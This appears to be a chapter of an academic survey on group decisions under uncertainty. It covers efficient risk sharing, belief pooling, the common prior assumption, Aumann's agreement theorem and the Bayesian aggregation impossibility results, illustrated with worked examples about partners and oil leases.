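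The answer depends on risk tolerance, which is $-u'(w)/u''(w)$ at wealth $w$. A person with a larger risk tolerance accepts more risk. Ben's tolerance equals his wealth, and Ana's is twice her wealth. Someone with the exponential utility function $-e^{-w/a}$ has the same tolerance, $a$, however rich she is. All three have HARA utility, meaning their tolerance is a straight-line function of wealth, $bw + a$. The slope $b$ is 1 for Ben, 2 for Ana and 0 for exponential utility.

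When partners share risk efficiently, the group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances, as Wilson proved. With shared beliefs, Borch's condition says that $\lambda_i u_i'(z_i)$ equals the group's marginal utility $u'(x)$ at every payoff. If the payoff rises slightly, both sides must fall by the same percentage. Writing $t_i$ for member $i$'s tolerance and $t$ for the group's, this means

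$$\frac{1}{t_i}\,\frac{dz_i}{dx} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz_i}{dx} = \frac{t_i}{t}.$$

Each member takes a share of the next dollar in proportion to her risk tolerance. The shares add up to one dollar, so $t$ must be the sum of the $t_i$.

If every member has HARA utility with the same slope, the group's tolerance is $bw + \sum_i a_i$, where $w$ is now the group's total wealth. Moving money from one member to another lowers the first one's tolerance by as much as it raises the other's, so the group's attitude to risk doesn't depend on who has the money, and hence not on the weights. If the slopes differ, it does depend on who has the money. When Ben and Ana have 4 between them, their joint tolerance is 5 if Ben has 3 and Ana has 1, and 7 if Ben has 1 and Ana has 3.

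The oil companies might all have exponential utility, with risk tolerances of \$10 million, \$20 million and \$30 million. A lease offers them an even chance of gaining \$100 million or losing \$30 million. None would take it alone. Together they have a tolerance of \$60 million, which makes the lease as good to them as a certain gain of about \$5.1 million. The efficient contract gives the companies one-sixth, one-third and one-half of every gain and loss, plus fixed payments among themselves. The fixed payments don't affect whether the lease is worth buying. Groups of this kind can also share several risks separately without losing efficiency. In other groups, Pratt and Zeckhauser point out, a member's efficient share of the gain on one stock may depend on how all the other stocks have done.

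### Gambles between two rejected lotteries

Pratt and Zeckhauser then prove that no other group behaves this way. If the members do not all have HARA utilities of the same slope, then from almost any division of wealth there are two lotteries that the group would reject however it divided them, yet every member would accept some gamble between the two. They call this a Horror, because the group "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects". Exceptions can occur only at isolated ratios of the welfare weights.

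Ben and Ana are a group of this kind, even when they agree on every probability. Suppose Ben has \$30,000 and Ana has \$250,000. A venture would replace their joint \$280,000 with \$20,000 or \$900,000 on a fair coin toss. If they divide the \$20,000 equally, and split the \$900,000 so that Ben gets \$90,000 and Ana \$810,000, both are exactly as well off as before. This division is efficient, so no other could make one of them better off without harming the other. Add a \$500 fee and they have to refuse the venture. They would also refuse to pay \$500 for nothing. But they would accept a fair coin toss between the venture with its fee and paying \$500 for nothing, if they divided the money like this:

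| Result | Chance | Total | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They pay the fee for nothing | 1/2 | \$279,500 | \$37,600 | \$241,900 |
| The venture fails | 1/4 | \$19,500 | \$8,000 | \$11,500 |
| The venture succeeds | 1/4 | \$899,500 | \$72,000 | \$827,500 |
| Certain sum of equal utility | | | \$30,040 | \$250,144 |

Ana is the bolder partner and has most to gain from better terms in the venture, so she gets better terms there, and Ben gets better terms when there is no venture. Each term sheet alone would be unacceptable because it makes one partner worse off, but the toss balances one against the other. The vacationing couple also wanted a toss between two trips, either of which they would have refused without the toss, but neither spouse could compensate the other. Ben and Ana violate independence even though they can pay each other any amount.

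The violation disappears if Ana and Ben fix their weights. Ben's utility is $\ln x$ and Ana's is $2\sqrt{x}$, with $x$ in units of \$10,000. With equal weights, keeping the money scores 11.20 and the venture without its fee scores 11.10. If Ana's weight is five-thirds of Ben's, keeping the money scores 17.77 and the same venture scores 17.90. With either set of weights, the pair acts as a single maximizer and would never pay \$500 to reach a toss between two worse options. They are willing to pay for the toss only because they have not committed to either set of weights.

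The theorem establishes that such gambles exist, but not their size. In the example, a venture that could cost the partners nearly everything produces an improvement worth \$184 to the two of them. Pratt and Zeckhauser conceded that, given real people's preferences and groups' procedures, "bizarre behaviors" may rarely arise. They also found that groups inherit some sensible properties from their members. If all the members are risk-averse, the group is too. They called a person "proper" if she would turn down two independent gambles together whenever she would turn down each alone. If every member is proper, the group will also turn down together any two independent gambles it would turn down separately, provided it divides the payoff of each gamble separately. They suspected that the same holds when the group divides the combined payoff, and a computer search found no counterexample, but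 they had no proof.

Hara and colleagues cite survey evidence that people's slopes vary a great deal. If each person's tolerance is a fixed fraction of her wealth, that fraction is her slope $b$. By the survey's figures, it is about 0.14 for the median person, 0.03 or less for the most cautious 5%, and 0.77 or more for the boldest 5%. Even when every member has HARA utility, differing slopes make the group's tolerance curve upward as the group gets richer, because the bolder members take a growing part of each extra dollar. The group's utility function then belongs to a different family from that of any member.

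The favorable case narrows further when the members' other wealth is uncertain. A partner with logarithmic utility whose salary is uncertain, and who can't share that risk with the group, generally stops behaving like a HARA maximizer toward new risks. A partner with exponential utility continues to behave like one, because an independent background risk doesn't change their risk tolerance.

### Partners with different beliefs

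Suppose next that the members have HARA utilities with the same slope $b$ above zero but disagree about the probabilities. Up to a constant, their marginal utilities are $(bw+a_i)^{-1/b}$. Putting these into Borch's condition and adding up the shares gives

$$\mu(w,s) = \Big[\sum_i \big(\lambda_i f_i(s)\big)^b\Big]^{1/b}\Big(bw + \sum_i a_i\Big)^{-1/b}.$$

This splits into a part for the state and a part for wealth, so the group passes Wilson's test for any fixed weights. But the weights appear in the part for the state, so they affect what the group believes. With logarithmic utility, $b$ is 1 and the group's density is the average of the members' densities weighted by $\lambda_i$, which is called linear pooling. Suppose Ben and Carla can buy a small stake that costs 60 cents and pays \$1 if more than half the tract has oil. With equal weights, they act on a probability of 62.5% and buy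 it. If Ben's weight is three times Carla's, they act on 56.25% and refuse.

For exponential utility, Borch's condition gives a different result. Write $A$ for the sum of the tolerances $a_i$. Taking logarithms and adding up the shares, one finds

$$\mu(w,s) = k\, e^{-w/A}\, \prod_i f_i(s)^{a_i/A}.$$

All the weights are in the constant $k$, which affects no choice. The group's beliefs are a geometric average of its members' beliefs, in which each member counts in proportion to her risk tolerance. Rescaling the averages so that they sum to one completes the method known as geometric pooling. (Later writers derive pooling rules from axioms; here the rule follows from efficient bargaining.)

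For example, a cautious company with a tolerance of \$1 million thinks the chance of oil is 0.2. A bolder one with a tolerance of \$3 million thinks it is 0.6. The exponents are one-quarter and three-quarters:

$$0.2^{1/4}\times 0.6^{3/4} \approx 0.456 \ \text{ (oil)}, \qquad 0.8^{1/4}\times 0.4^{3/4} \approx 0.476 \ \text{ (dry)}.$$

The group's probability of oil is $0.456/(0.456+0.476)$, or about 0.49. A linear average with the same weights would be 0.50. The cautious company takes a quarter of any project's payoff and the bold one takes three-quarters. They also make a side bet in which the cautious company pays about \$820,000 if there is oil and receives about \$520,000 if the well is dry. Each company expects to profit from the bet, given its own probabilities. They would make the same bet whichever project they chose, or if they chose none.

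Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that exponential utility is the only case of this kind. If the members' beliefs differ and they do not all have constant risk tolerance, the group will accept gambles between rejected lotteries from almost any division of wealth. This covers Ben and Carla, who a few pages ago acted as a single individual with density $\tfrac12+s$. There is no contradiction between the results, because Wilson asked about one set of weights and Pratt and Zeckhauser asked about all of them. Taken together, the results are as follows:

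| | Acts as one individual at fixed weights | Acts as the same individual at all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Members share beliefs | Always | HARA utilities with the same slope |
| Members' beliefs differ | HARA utilities with the same slope, and special groups such as the trio | Exponential utilities |

Pratt and Zeckhauser regard Wilson's results as mainly of historical interest now that the stricter question has been answered. That seems too severe, because a partnership with a standing contract does have fixed weights, so the left-hand column applies to it. The right-hand column applies to groups that renegotiate their shares for each new project.

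A group's probability for a state can fall outside the range of its members' probabilities, as Gollier (2003) notes in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, so it is not always a reasonable summary of their opinions. It is the price at which the group will bet once its members have finished betting with one another. Suppose two companies, each with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of \$1 million, disagree about whether a pipeline will go north or south, and both think there is a 20% chance that the government will cancel it. One thinks north has a 72% chance and south 8%, while the other thinks the reverse. In their efficient side bet, each wins about \$1.1 million from the other if the route it expects is chosen. Geometric pooling gives cancellation a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.24+0.24)$, or 29%. Each company would then pay up to 29 cents for a small claim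 to \$1 in the event of cancellation, because an extra dollar is worth less to it if the route it expects is chosen and it wins the side bet. An extra dollar is worth more to it if it loses the bet, but it thinks that is unlikely.

### Beliefs that change with wealth

Gollier shows that outside the favorable cases, a group's beliefs generally depend on its wealth. He ranks the states from worse to better and measures a person's pessimism by the percentage rate at which her probabilities fall as the states improve. If a group shares risk efficiently, its pessimism is the average of its members' pessimism, weighted by their risk tolerances. Someone with no tolerance for risk bears none of it, and her beliefs don't affect what the group does. Risk tolerances usually change with wealth, and when they change at different rates, the weights change too. Gollier proves that the group's pessimism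 is independent of its wealth for all possible beliefs of its members only if they have HARA utilities of the same slope.

The beliefs implied by Ben and Ana's multipliers depend on how much they have to divide. Ben thinks $s=1$ and $s=\tfrac12$ are equally likely, and Ana thinks $s=1$ is twice as likely as $s=\tfrac12$. The pair acts as though $s=1$ were 1.46 times as likely as $s=\tfrac12$ when they have 2 to divide, and 1.65 times as likely when they have 6. Ana's risk tolerance grows faster than Ben's as they get richer, so her belief gets more weight. One can also describe the same numbers as a state-dependent utility. Under either description, an observer who inferred the pair's beliefs from small projects would mispredict their choices among large ones.

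The discrepancy can be large when the group is an entire economy. Economists often explain asset prices by imagining one representative investor with the average belief. In one of Gollier's simulations, disagreement about the likelihood of a boom made the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) four times as large, while disagreement mostly about a crash reduced it. For economies that a single belief cannot represent, Norman (2025), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proposes a representative investor who is not an expected-utility maximizer, although everyone in the economy is. This investor has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the least favorable of them. Norman proves that such an investor can reproduce the economy's prices and trades when total wealth is the same in every state, and he extends the result to risky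 total wealth by adding an earlier stage of investment.

### What the theory leaves out

These results apply to partners who care only about money and can't affect a project by working harder. If Ben manages the drilling and takes more care when he has a larger share, how the partners divide the payoff affects the payoff, so they can't solve for the shares one state at a time. Private information also causes problems, because a member may gain by misreporting what she knows about a project. Kobayashi (1980), in *Equilibrium Contracts for Syndicates with Differential Information*, studies syndicates whose members have different private information, which requires a new account of which contracts a group could settle on.

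Side bets must be enforceable, because the cautious oil company has to pay its \$820,000 after the oil has appeared, when it would rather keep the money. Pratt and Zeckhauser add that the partners must agree on the bets before any results come in, and that the facts they bet on must become public whatever the group decides to do. Without enforceable bets, a syndicate loses the arrangement that allowed members with different beliefs to act as one individual.

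The theory also assumes that partners don't change their beliefs when they learn what the others believe. When the bold company offers to bet on oil at odds the cautious one finds generous, the cautious one accepts without wondering what the other knows. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that the partners may have shared all their information and "agreed to disagree". They acknowledge that a 1976 paper by Robert Aumann argued that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree.

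## The common prior assumption (1967–2006)

The partners in the last section agreed on a contract without asking where their beliefs came from. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that more than half the tract has oil, and Carla thinks there is a 75% chance. But Carla may know something that Ben doesn't. Suppose both started out thinking all values of $s$ equally likely, and Carla then drilled a test hole at a random spot and struck oil. A random hole strikes oil with probability $s$, so Bayes' rule multiplies her density by $s$. After rescaling, it is $2s$, the density she had in the last section. If she tells Ben about the hole, his density becomes $2s$ too, and they no longer have a reason to bet.

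In this story Ben and Carla have a common prior, a single probability distribution that each agent updates on its own information to reach its beliefs. Economists often assume that rational people share a common prior. If they do, talking can in principle give a group the shared beliefs that Harsanyi's 1955 theorem requires.

### One lottery behind every opinion

The assumption entered economics through game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, a three-part paper of 1967–68, Harsanyi studied games whose players don't know one another's aims or information. A company bidding for a lease may not know what its rival's geologists have found, or what the rival thinks the company's own geologists have found, or what the rival thinks the company thinks about that, and so on. Harsanyi replaced this infinite regress with an imaginary lottery. Each player has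 a type, which covers everything the player knows and wants. The lottery draws all the types together from a single probability distribution that every player knows. Each player learns only its own type and can then work out probabilities for the others' types by Bayes' rule. Since all the players know that the others reason in the same way, the distribution also determines their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

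Harsanyi saw the common prior assumption as more than a modelling device. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, attributes to him the view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. On this view, any difference in rational people's beliefs must come from a difference in their information.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann asked what happens when two such people know each other's opinions. His answer depends on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between Ana and Ben if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

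Formally, each person's information divides the possible states into cells. Ana can tell which of her cells contains the true state, but she can't tell apart the states within it, so she knows whatever is true throughout that cell. Let $M$ be the set of states that can be reached from the true state by a series of moves, each between two states that Ana or Ben can't tell apart. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" allows one more move, so an event is common knowledge exactly when it holds everywhere in $M$.

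The theorem concerns posteriors, which are probabilities after updating: if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for the event $A$ is $q_1$ and Ben's is $q_2$. The set $M$ consists of whole cells of Ana's, say $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and her posterior is $q_1$ in every one of them. Hence $P(A \cap C_j) = q_1 P(C_j)$ for each cell, and adding these equations gives

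$$P(A \cap M) = q_1\, P(M).$$

$M$ also consists of whole cells of Ben's, so the same steps give $P(A \cap M) = q_2\, P(M)$, and therefore $q_1 = q_2$. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics was trivial given the right framework.

Two people with the same prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states. Ana can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. Ana's posterior is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's posterior. But Ben can't rule out state 3, in which Ana would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

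### Talking until they agree

Ana and Ben can make their posteriors common knowledge by talking. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) considered two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their posteriors and revise them after every announcement. They proved that the posteriors become equal if each agent's information partition has finitely many cells.

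Suppose there are nine equally likely states. Ana's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. They want to know the probability of the event {3, 4}, and the true state is 1.

| Speaker | States the speaker thinks possible | Probability announced | States that the announcement publicly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
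| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | none |

Ana would have started with 0 if the state were 7, 8 or 9, so her announcement of 1/3 rules out those states. Ben already knew this and stays at 1/2, which he could not have announced in state 5 or 6. Ana learns nothing about the state from his answer and repeats 1/3, but her repetition gives Ben new information. If the state had been 4, Ana would have begun with {4, 5, 6}, and Ben's answer would have made her certain of the event. Since she isn't certain, Ben rules out 4 and lowers his probability to 1/3.

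The two agents eventually agreed, though an outsider who heard only their first three announcements might have thought they were stuck. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that for any number $n$, there are cases in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for $n-1$ rounds and agree in the next.

Agents can agree on a probability without sharing what they know. Suppose Ana sees one fair coin, Ben sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Both think the chance is 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree at once, and saying so reveals nothing. If they had described their coins, they would have known the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. If Ana's coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, Ben's posterior is 0.6 when he sees heads and 0.4 when he sees tails, so his announcement reveals how his coin landed.

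### Why averaging is not the same as talking

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people think all values of the bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. Someone who sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and someone who sees tails puts it at 1/3. If they saw different results and tell each other their probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise to 1/2.

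The answer in this example equals the average of their opinions only by coincidence. If both had seen heads, both would announce 2/3 and then move to 3/4, which is not a weighted average of 2/3 and 2/3. Linear pooling, which gave Ben and Carla a 62.5% chance that more than half the tract has oil, also gives the wrong answer when their disagreement comes from Carla's test hole. Given her evidence, both should think the chance is 75%.

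The numbers are harder to interpret when people don't know how much evidence lies behind them. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail arrives at 2/3, as does someone who has seen a single head. Aumann supposes that two people have each seen four tosses, with three heads for one and three tails for the other, but that neither knows how many tosses the other saw. They may still disagree after their first exchange, but by his theorem they will keep revising until they agree. He adds that trying to reconcile people's probabilities makes sense if the people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their differences are "innate".

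When members of a group with a common prior learn different things, their beliefs thus differ until they communicate. Before Carla drills her test hole, she and Ben assign the same probabilities to everything, including what the hole will reveal, so Harsanyi's 1955 theorem covers their comparisons of plans such as "buy the lease if the hole strikes oil". Once Carla knows the result and Ben doesn't, the theorem doesn't cover their choices until she tells him. The theorem also requires a group's members to agree on the probability of every event that matters to the decision. When Ana and Ben agree that their coins have an even chance of matching, they still disagree about the probability that Ana's landed heads.

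### What an offer to bet reveals

Suppose Carla, who has seen the result of her test hole, offers Ben 62.5 cents for a promise to pay her \$1 if more than half the tract has oil. Ben puts the chance at 50%, but he should refuse. Carla would make this offer only if she had struck oil, because she would put the chance at 25% if the hole were dry. If she struck oil, the chance is 75%, so Ben would lose 12.5 cents on average by accepting, rather than gain the 12.5 cents he would expect at 50%.

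Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Their traders are risk-averse, have a common prior and divide their risks efficiently before receiving private information. If it is then common knowledge that they are all willing to make a further trade, none of them expects to gain from it.

The argument resembles Aumann's. Suppose it were common knowledge that somebody expected to gain from the trade and nobody expected to lose. Before any information arrived, the traders could have planned to make the trade whenever the state fell in $M$ and to keep their original holdings otherwise. Under their shared prior, that plan would have been better for at least one trader and worse for none, so the original division would not have been efficient.

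Partners with a common prior can still trade to spread risk, as the companies with different risk tolerances did when they divided a lease, but they can't bet on a difference of opinion that all of them know about. The cautious oil company and the bold one can therefore make their side bet, from which each expected to profit, only if they have different priors or fail to consider what the other's willingness to bet reveals.

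Economists later proved a converse for models with finitely many states. If the agents' beliefs can't have come from a common prior, there is some bet among them that each would expect to win, whatever she had learned. An observer can therefore detect different priors from the bets people would accept. Infinite models can behave differently. In some examples in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, agents cannot agree on a trade beforehand but agree on one after receiving their information.

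Some of these results still hold when agents make mistakes in reasoning. People often overlook what they could learn from an absence of evidence, such as a watchdog not barking in a Sherlock Holmes story. Geanakoplos (1989) identified the errors under which agents still cannot agree to disagree, and those under which they still cannot knowingly speculate against each other. Speculation is harder to rule out, because some agents who can never agree to disagree about a probability can still bet against each other.

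### How much they have to say

Agreement would be of little use to a group if it took a lifetime of conversation. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, suspected at first that this was why honest people go on disagreeing, and then proved otherwise. In his model, two agents with a common prior estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 by announcing their current expectations in turn. They count as agreeing if their estimates differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This takes at most

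$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

messages, however much the agents know. To come within 0.25 of each other with probability 75%, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most 1,000.

The proof tracks the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over the prior. When Ana announces her estimate, Ben forms a new one from hers and everything he already knows. The average square of his estimate then exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. As long as the gap is larger than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, each message raises the average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average square can't exceed 1 because the estimates never do, so this can continue for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

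An exact expectation could take many digits to write down, so each agent can instead say whether its expectation is above, below or close to the estimate of an imaginary onlooker who has heard only the conversation. This increases the number of messages by at most a constant factor. Aaronson extends the result to larger groups whose members pass messages along a network.

The computation is much harder than the communication. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, an expression that equals about 262,000 even in the undemanding 64-message case. He conceded that the procedure was not practical. Agents may also need to communicate more when they discuss what to do instead of what is true. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that agents who tell each other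 which action they expect to be best may need arbitrarily many bits, even in simple decision problems.

Real arguments don't go as Aaronson's model predicts. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect that telling Bob her estimate will raise his to 90% on average, though he might end at 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Few people expect this when they enter an argument.

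### Whether rational people must share a prior

Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do in fact "disagree heartily". He didn't think this settled the matter, because each person may suspect the other of the kind of systematic errors that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Stephen Morris, who was less willing to explain disagreement away, argued that an assumption ruling out public disagreement among apparently rational people is bound to miss important features of the world.

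Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, also asked why economists treat probabilities and utilities so differently. In Savage's theory, an observer infers both from one person's choices. Economists accept that one spouse likes tennis and the other likes shopping, but they usually build their models so that everybody has the same prior, though Savage's axioms give them no reason to. As *Rationality of Belief* points out, economists define a rational belief, like a rational preference, by internal consistency alone, and an oil company with a prior of 0.2 can be as consistent as one with a prior of 0.6. Some economists fear that if priors may differ, a model can explain anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects this, as Morris did, and tries to derive substantial results without a common prior.

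Faruk Gul doubted that the common prior assumption always has a meaning. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), he responded to Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), which used a common prior to present equilibrium in games as a consequence of Bayesian rationality. Gul considered two ways to read the model. The states and cells may only record what people now believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case, there was never a time before anyone had information, and a claim about people's beliefs at that time is empty. On the other reading, there was such a time. Gul called this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian". An observer also could not apply Savage's method to it, because the method infers people's beliefs from their choices, and nobody was choosing anything before they had learned anything.

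In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul extend the worry to any notion of efficiency that relies on such an early stage, including the one Milgrom and Stokey's theorem starts from.

Aumann replied in the same issue of *Econometrica*. According to Hanson's summary of the exchange in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Aumann's side held that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, and that common knowledge of rationality therefore implies a common prior. Gul and Morris did not find this compelling. This argument does seem to restate Harsanyi's view more than defend it.

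Bonanno and Nehring (1996) give a better answer to Gul's charge that the assumption is meaningless. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* restates versions of the assumption as conditions that make sense without an early stage. The betting test doesn't need an early stage either, because whether some bet would attract everyone depends only on what people believe now. These answers show that the assumption has a meaning, but they give no reason to think it is true.

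### Where priors come from

One argument for the assumption is that whatever made two people's priors differ can be treated as information they received. For example, if they differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and what they learned at school counts as information. Aaronson reports that Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson took this reasoning back as far as the genes people receive at conception. Even in that case, he asks how much you should trust an opinion if you know that other genes would have given you the opposite one.

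Hanson made this question exact. In a standard model everyone knows everyone's prior, so nobody can wonder how the priors arose. He therefore gives each agent $i$ a pre-prior $q_i$, which represents what the agent thinks it would have been reasonable to believe before anyone's prior was settled. The pre-priors of different agents may differ. His only substantial requirement, which he calls pre-rationality, is that an agent's prior must be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of which priors everyone received:

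$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E) \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

Suppose a sister and brother own a tract of land that may contain oil. She inherited a gene for optimism and has a prior of 80% that there is oil, while he inherited a gene for pessimism and has a prior of 40%. She accepts the usual account of inheritance: they could just as easily have received each other's genes, and the swap wouldn't have affected whether there was oil. Her pre-prior therefore gives oil the same probability whichever sibling got which gene. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 80% given that she is the optimist and he is the pessimist, and 40% given the reverse, so she can't be pre-rational and accept the usual account of inheritance.

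To keep her prior, she has to believe that she would have been an optimist only if oil really was more likely. She must also believe that her brother's temperament, once she has taken account of her own, provides no information about the oil at all. He has to believe the same things with the roles reversed. They can therefore hold different priors only by disagreeing about how the priors arose, and no ordinary theory of genes supports either of them. Hanson thinks that the same goes for most of what children pick up from the adults around them. If agents agree enough about the origins of their priors, their priors must be the same. (Running copies of one AI model, which share their weights, are an obvious candidate.)

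The weak point is pre-rationality itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay about Hanson's paper, describes it as requiring an agent to treat the details of its own creation like an update, and calls the argument worth careful thought but "not clearly right". The sister never held her pre-prior or used it to make a choice, so she can reject it without violating any of Savage's axioms. She can also say that everyone has to start with some beliefs, and that any belief she adopted in place of her prior would have an origin too.

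If both siblings accept pre-rationality and the usual account of inheritance, they must start from the same probability of oil, but Hanson's condition doesn't determine whether that probability should be 80%, 40% or something else. If they reject the condition and keep their priors, they can exchange all their evidence and still disagree, and they will have to decide about the tract with conflicting beliefs.

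## Impossibility when beliefs differ (1979–1998)

The sister who thinks there is an 80% chance of oil and the brother who thinks the chance is 40% may still want to decide about their tract together. They could compromise by averaging their probabilities and their utilities, then choosing the option with the highest expected utility under those averages. A group that always did this would be a single expected-utility maximizer, but it would sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

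Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts an example that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob have to choose between $x$ and $y$, whose outcomes depend on which of two states is true.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of $x$ in states 1 and 2 | Utility of $y$ in states 1 and 2 | Expected utility of $x$ | Expected utility of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
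| Alice | 0.2 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averages | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer $y$, but the averages favor $x$. This happens because multiplying average probabilities by average utilities also multiplies each person's utilities by the other's probabilities. Alice's utilities with Bob's probabilities favor $x$ by 7.9 to 2.5, and Bob's utilities with Alice's probabilities favor it by 7.6 to 3.4. Nobody holds either combination, yet together they make up half of the group's calculation and outweigh Alice's and Bob's actual preferences for $y$.

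Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a cleverer kind of average would not help. They considered rules that meet four conditions:

1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
3. When the members agree on the probabilities, the group adopts them.
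4. The group's choices are always Pareto optimal, so it never passes over an option that all its members prefer.

The only rules that meet all four take the group's probabilities from a single member and ignore what the others believe.

### The proof

Dropping the first two conditions, so that a group can combine its members' views without keeping beliefs and values apart, does not remove the impossibility for groups of two. In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered two agents who differ in both their beliefs and their utilities. They showed that, however the group forms its ranking, the only expected-utility rankings that agree with every preference the two agents share are the agents' own.

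*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) extended the result to larger groups in Savage's framework. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (Mongin 1998) used Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which the proof is shorter.

Suppose member $i$ has probabilities $p_i$ and utility function $u_i$, and the group has probabilities $q$ and utility function $v$. The group is indifferent between two acts whenever all its members are. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework one can mix acts just as one mixes lotteries, and the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. Both steps of Harsanyi's proof therefore work for acts, and the group must rank them by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. If we choose the scales so that some outcome has utility 0 for every member and for the group, then for every act $f$,

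$$\sum_s q(s)\,v(f(s)) = \sum_s \sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)).$$

Now take an act that gives the outcome $x$ in state $s$ and the zero outcome in every other state. All the other terms disappear, which leaves

$$q(s)\,v(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x).$$

The left side is a number for the state times a number for the outcome, so a single maximizer gives more weight to likely states but ranks outcomes the same way in every state. The right side weights each member's utility by $w_i p_i(s)$, so she has more influence in the states she thinks likely. If the members want different things, the group's ranking of outcomes can change from state to state.

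The vacationing couple can illustrate this. Suppose they can make their trip depend on the result of an election, which has no effect on how much either of them would enjoy it. The tennis player thinks there is a 90% chance that the government will win, and the shopper thinks there is a 10% chance. With equal weights, the right-hand side of the formula gives these scores:

| Option | If the government wins | If the government loses |
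|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 8.6$ | $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -2.6$ |
| Paris | $0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times 10 = -2.6$ | $0.1 \times (-4) + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.6$ |
| Staying home | 0 | 0 |

The couple wants to go to the Bahamas if the government wins and to Paris if it loses. In effect, the spouses are betting the choice of trip on the election. Each expects to win, so each values this plan at 8.6, compared with 3 for a coin toss between the trips.

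Now compare the plan with its reverse, which is Paris if the government wins and the Bahamas if it loses. Both spouses value the reverse at −2.6. A single maximizer would agree with them about the two plans only if

$$\big[q(\text{win}) - q(\text{lose})\big]\,\big[v(\text{Bahamas}) - v(\text{Paris})\big] > 0.$$

The two brackets must have the same sign, so the couple either thinks the government will probably win and prefers the Bahamas, or thinks it will probably lose and prefers Paris. The couple therefore has to side with the same spouse on both the election and the trip.

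The remaining algebra shows that the couple has to copy that spouse exactly. Probabilities sum to one, so adding up the formula over the states gives $v = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$. Substituting this for $v$ and rearranging,

$$w_1\big[q(s) - p_1(s)\big]u_1(x) + w_2\big[q(s) - p_2(s)\big]u_2(x) = 0.$$

This must hold for every outcome and state, so if neither utility function is a multiple of the other, both coefficients must be zero. So either $w_1 = 0$ or $q = p_1$, and either $w_2 = 0$ or $q = p_2$. Since $q$ can't equal two different beliefs, one spouse has a weight of zero. If that is the shopper, then $q = p_1$ and $v = w_1u_1$, and the couple's ranking is the tennis player's (or its reverse, if $w_1$ is negative).

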